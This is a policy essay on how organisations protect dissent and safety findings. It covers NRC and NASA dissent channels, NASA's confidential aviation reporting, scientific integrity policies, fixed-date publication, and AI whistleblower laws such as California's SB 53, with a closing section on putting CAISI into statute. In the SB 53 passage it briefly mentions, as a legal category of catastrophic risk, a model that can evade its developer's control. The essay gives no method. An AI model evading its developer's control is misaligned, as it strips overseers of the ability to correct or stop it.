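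Some NRC staff have gone outside these routes. In 2016 seven of the agency's electrical engineers petitioned it under their own names, using a rule open to any member of the public. They asked it to act on a design weakness that had disabled safety equipment at an Illinois plant four years earlier. They had apparently lost patience with the normal channels.

Recorded dissent makes its author easier to identify, which a frightened expert wants to avoid, and the people who judge it work for the organisation that made the decision. Its advantage is that it leaves a dated document, which a manager can reject but can't easily soften. Investigators can also find it later, as they did with the objections of the FAA's specialists.

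### A second signature at NASA

After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, the accident investigators objected that one organisation controlled the shuttle's cost, schedule and safety waivers. A manager under pressure to launch on time could therefore decide which technical requirements to waive. The investigators recommended a separate technical authority that would have to approve any waiver. They took the idea partly from the US Navy's submarine safety programme, in which the people who operate the boats can't waive technical requirements on their own.

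Under this arrangement, an engineer needs fewer people's permission to raise a problem, and the project needs one more person's permission to ignore it. One objection is that project engineers might start passing every hard question to the separate authority and stop doing their own safety work. The investigators answered that the programme manager would still be responsible for daily operations, where most decisions don't involve a waiver. They also expected the change in culture to take years and to need support from the top.

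In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and they put their objections on record. Discovery flew safely in July. One safe flight is little evidence of whether the two men were right about the odds, but Griffin knew whose advice he was rejecting and why, and a dissent channel can't guarantee more than that.

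A technical authority needs its own engineers, but their jobs are tempting to cut because they don't build anything. According to one account from 2003, NASA's programme for uncrewed rockets already had independent engineers and an excellent launch record, but it had to borrow those engineers from elsewhere in the agency and hide the arrangement from budget-cutters.

### Confidential reports in aviation

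In December 1974 an airliner descending towards Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had almost made the same mistake on the same approach. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach anyone outside the company.

The FAA invited pilots to report their mistakes, but pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. A pilot sends NASA an account with a name and telephone number, and an analyst may call back with questions. NASA then removes the identifying details and returns the part of the form with the pilot's name on it. The FAA normally imposes no fine or suspension for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents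 or crimes.

The system lowers the chance of identification and the penalty, and it has collected more than two million reports. The waiver gives pilots a selfish reason to file, so the total partly reflects how many pilots wanted protection. Researchers also can't use the number of reports to estimate how often a mistake happens, because nobody knows how many pilots stayed silent.

Aviation's practice of removing names from safety reports would be harder to copy in an AI company. Thousands of pilots fly similar approaches, whereas perhaps five people ran a particular safety test. Even with the name removed, the company could narrow the likely authors to those five, and tools that search staff messages could narrow them down further.

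Protecting people who speak up also doesn't oblige anyone to publish what they say. In a separate project, NASA interviewed about 24,000 airline pilots, who spoke freely about safety problems. When the Associated Press asked for the results, NASA refused, arguing that they could damage public confidence in airlines and hurt the airlines' business. After an outcry in 2007, Griffin promised to release the data, and NASA published a first batch on December 31.

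### NASA's ombuds programme in 2025

An ombuds is a neutral go-between who hears concerns in confidence and takes them to someone who can act. NASA set up its ombuds programme about twenty years ago, after the Columbia accident, so that staff could raise safety and performance problems without fear of retaliation. Such a programme ought to survive the sort of pressure NASA faced in 2025, when the White House had proposed cutting the agency's budget from about $24.9 billion to $18.8 billion and nearly 4,000 employees had chosen to leave.

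On 29 September 2025, Democratic staff of the Senate Commerce Committee published *The Destruction of NASA's Mission*. It alleges that the White House budget office had been directing NASA to carry out proposed cuts before Congress had voted on them, and that employees had become afraid to raise safety concerns. The committee's summary, *New Democratic Staff Report*, adds that a whistleblower described the ombuds programme as "compromised", in a way that was "preventing people from filtering concerns upward", and said staff were "expected not to bring safety concerns forward". Another whistleblower had nearly halted a dangerous test because too few people were left to run it safely.

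The evidence for these claims varies. The claim about early budget cuts is supported by emails from NASA's acting head, who told staff in June to start aligning their work with the president's request. The allegation about the ombuds programme relies on one unnamed person, and the summary gives no example of a concern that the programme lost or exposed. Staff working for the party opposing the cuts published the summary the day before the government's funding ran out.

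In response, NASA's associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, told Spaceflight Now that "the report is false" and that NASA "will never compromise on safety" (*Report argues NASA is illegally using President's Budget Request*, 2025). He defended the agency's handling of its budget but did not specifically address the ombuds programme.

*I'm a former astronaut* independently supports the claim that people were afraid. In it, Reisman describes visiting the Johnson Space Center in March 2025, where none of the employees he spoke to felt secure in their jobs. He had asked to meet members of staff groups that the administration had banned, such as those for women and Hispanic employees, so the people he met probably had more to fear than most. He argues that engineers at least voiced their concerns before the Challenger and Columbia disasters, and worries that the next group might not. He doesn't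 mention the ombuds programme.

The allegation is plausible but unproven. NASA could test it without naming anyone, by publishing how many people contacted the ombuds each year and how many concerns reached a senior manager. A sharp fall in 2025 would be a bad sign, particularly because staff had so much to worry about that year.

An ombuds can protect an engineer from her supervisor because the agency's leaders have authority over both. The ombuds is much less able to protect her when the threat comes through those leaders, who control the ombuds programme's budget and staff. The Senate Commerce Committee reports that a whistleblower believed threats to senior officials were driving NASA's compliance with the budget request. Staff will stop using an ombuds if they even suspect it is unsafe. The NASA whistleblowers took their concerns to Congress, which the agency's leaders don't control.

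### Scientific integrity policies

Scientific integrity policies permit a wider range of dissent. Many US agencies adopted them after a 2009 memorandum from President Obama. A typical policy forbids officials to suppress or alter findings for political reasons, lets scientists speak to reporters about their work, and provides for an officer to investigate complaints. For the hydrologist, such a policy would settle whether she may publish the 1-in-50 figure, but it wouldn't stop the senator from cutting the office's budget afterwards.

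The evidence that scientific integrity policies work is weak. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Fish and Wildlife Service both had one by 2012, yet scientists at both reported more political interference in 2018 than in earlier surveys. The surveys can't show whether interference would have been worse without the policies.

A case at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) shows how integrity policies can fail. In September 2019 President Trump said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and forecasters in Birmingham announced that it didn't. NOAA then issued an unsigned statement criticising the forecasters, who had been right. An outside panel investigated under the agency's integrity policy and concluded in 2020 that the acting head, Neil Jacobs, had violated it. He kept his job, and in 2025 the Senate confirmed him as head of NOAA. A young forecaster could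 conclude that the policy would establish who was right, but that officials who were wrong would face no serious consequences.

Presidents can also rewrite the policies. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to reverse Biden-era changes to those policies, and put political appointees in charge of handling alleged violations of his new standards. The standards include openness about uncertainty and negative results. That would help the hydrologist if someone neutral enforced them, but a political appointee is in a poor position to protect her from the politician who appointed him.

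### Publishing on a date set in advance

When findings are published by default on a known date, nobody needs courage to release them. An official who wants to withhold a finding has to intervene, and others can see that it is missing.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its monthly employment figures on dates fixed in advance. On 1 August 2025 it reported weak hiring in July and cut its estimates for the previous two months by 258,000 jobs. Trump accused its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, of rigging the numbers, without offering evidence, and fired her that day, although the law gives commissioners a four-year term. The bureau still published its next report on schedule, on 5 September, and it also showed weak hiring. The fixed date had protected the figures even though the commissioner lost her job. This doesn't show whether her dismissal affected slower decisions, such as which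 new surveys the bureau proposes.

An agency needs funding to keep to fixed publication dates. A government shutdown that autumn delayed one jobs report by weeks and prevented the bureau from carrying out its October household survey.

Some computer security teams set publication deadlines for findings that could help an attacker. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A government AI laboratory could do something similar by announcing each test when it starts and releasing at least a summary after a set period. That period would have to begin when the test starts rather than when the report is finished, because a nervous manager could leave a report unfinished for years. A deadline would still not help if nobody proposed the test.

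SB 53, which the California Legislature passed in 2025, requires the state's emergency services office to report annually, starting in 2027, on serious incidents involving the most capable AI models. These reports will be anonymised and combined, so readers may learn that a type of failure occurred without learning whose model failed. The law also allows fines of up to $1 million for large developers that don't publish required documents.

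### What the law protects for AI staff

Whistleblower laws mainly reduce the penalty for speaking, by letting people who lose their jobs over it get them back or win compensation. Most of these laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, as the signers of the right-to-warn letter complained.

The table sets out the three most relevant laws and bills as they stood in early December 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblowing directive | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
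| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Covers breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Proposed |
| Who | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Staff, contractors, suppliers, job applicants, former workers and others, if EU law governs the working relationship | Current and former employees and contractors |
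| Which disclosures | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of the state's frontier AI rules | A suspected breach of EU law | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues who can act | The employer or public authorities, and the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers or colleagues who can act |

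SB 53 has been in force since January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. It defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The danger must be foreseeable and material, and involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as give expert-level help with a biological weapon or evade its developer's control. The researcher needs reasonable cause to believe the danger meets this definition, but doesn't have to be right.

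Large developers must let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates, and show the reports every quarter to officers and directors, except those a report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge deciding whether to intervene before trial must consider "the chilling effect on other covered employees".

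SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees who assess critical safety incidents, which most people at an AI company don't do. An economist or product engineer who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. Nobody can yet say how often safety staff have used SB 53, because the attorney general's first annual summary of their reports isn't due until 2027.

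Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the 2019 whistleblowing directive to breaches of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). Koivula and Koch explain that people may report to their employer or go straight to the authorities. They can go public if neither responds properly, generally within three months. They can also go public if they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent or that the authorities would collude with the company. The employer has to prove that any punishment had nothing to do with the report.

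Staff can also write to the EU's AI Office through an encrypted tool. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office should acknowledge a report within seven working days and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Since August, the Commission has been able to act on what it learns by demanding documents, examining models and fining developers, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

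The directive protects people who report a suspected breach, so an alarming finding isn't enough by itself. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a dangerous test result may itself be a breach. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether this duty covers risks from models that a company uses only internally. They also warned that some countries might be slow to update their national laws. A bigger limitation, which AIWI points out, is that the protection against retaliation depends on having a contract under EU law, and most staff at the leading American companies presumably don't have one. Google DeepMind's London staff are also outside the EU, although British law has protected certain reports of likely danger to health or safety since the late 1990s.

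The American bill comes closest to protecting people who report dangers when nobody has broken a law. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider it the strongest proposal because it covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger. Federal employees have had protection under that standard for decades, and courts haven't required them to show that a catastrophe is imminent. So a tester at CAISI may already be better protected than a researcher at the company whose model she tests.

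The bill's wording is slightly narrower than that description, because it protects reports about a company's failure to respond appropriately to a danger. A researcher who discovers a danger on Monday and tells Congress on Tuesday might have to argue that her employer had already failed to respond.

Under the law, a researcher who wins her case would get her job back and twice the pay she had lost, and no contract could waive these rights. This would make speaking much less ruinous, but still risky. Suppose she earns $400,000 a year and spends two years out of work while the case continues. She would receive $1.6 million if she won, a net gain of $800,000, and would be $800,000 worse off if she lost. She would break even at a 50% chance of winning, before counting damages, legal costs, unvested shares or the effect on her reputation. At a 30% chance, her expected loss from speaking would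 be $320,000.

The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In late September Grassley had tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical language in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating at the start of December. If neither the bill nor the amendment passes before the new Congress meets in January, supporters will have to start again.

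How these rules would treat four different findings shows where the gaps are.

- A model gives novices expert help in making a pathogen, and the company plans to release it anyway. SB 53 probably protects a safety researcher who tells the attorney general, and the American bill would protect her too. In the EU, the release would probably be a reportable breach.
- A chatbot gives worse medical advice than its rival, and harms people one at a time. SB 53 doesn't apply, because no single incident is large enough. The American bill might, if the company ignored a specific danger to health.
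- An economist finds that AI is eliminating jobs faster than the company has said. None of the three is likely to help.
- A company's main model loses a fair comparison with a competitor's. Again, none is likely to help.

Protection covers a finding only if it reveals a breach or a danger serious enough to meet the legal test. Being sound or unwelcome is not enough. SB 53 and the American bill also protect disclosures to officials rather than to journalists, so a finding may reach the attorney general without reaching customers or other researchers.

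California's protections could also disappear. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July, would replace state safety laws for the most advanced models (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, has since been reworking it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Whether staff would lose protection depends on the bill's final text and on whether Congress also passes its own whistleblower protections.

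### Putting CAISI into law

No statute sets out CAISI's duties, which helps explain why the White House could stop its reports so easily. On 25 June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte to change that, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer explains that the bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the unit's existing work into law and authorise $20 million for it. It would also commission a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more powers. An earlier draft of a broader bill would have authorised $100 million. By mid-September none of the AI bills the committee cleared over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena.

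A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish, because an official can reorganise an office with a memorandum, but repealing a law takes both houses of Congress. Experts may also be more willing to join a unit they expect to outlast the next election.

The proposed FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Having several licensed assessors would reduce the damage if one softened its findings under pressure. But if AI companies choose and pay their own assessors, an assessor known for harsh reports could lose business.

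Critics of the statutory approach can reasonably object that legally independent bodies still depend on budgets and companies. The CDC had a secure place in law when Congress took $2.6 million from its injury centre, and McEntarfer's four-year term didn't protect her. Even if a law authorised spending of $20 million, Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The amount is also small, and about a third of CAISI's $15 million for 2026 came from a loan.

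Laws can reduce some of this dependence. The NRC recovers most of its budget through fees that nuclear plants must pay by law, so no plant owner can punish it by withholding money, although Congress still decides how much it may spend. Laws can also make access to models compulsory. The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the government covered models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that testers would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and that release would generally depend on developers carrying out the testers' recommendations.

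That would largely remove the fear that a company might stop sharing its models after a harsh report. But the bill gives the access to the National Security Agency, which rarely publishes its findings, rather than to CAISI. More dissenting analysis might therefore reach government officials, but less of it would be likely to reach anyone else.

Compulsory access doesn't guarantee candour either. The FAA has had legal power over aircraft makers for decades, and its managers still sided with Boeing against their own specialists. The most useful addition to a statute for CAISI would probably be a requirement to publish a summary of every evaluation by a fixed date and explain any omissions in writing. A future White House could still cut CAISI's budget or replace its director, but it could no longer withhold a finished report simply by telling CAISI to stop publishing.
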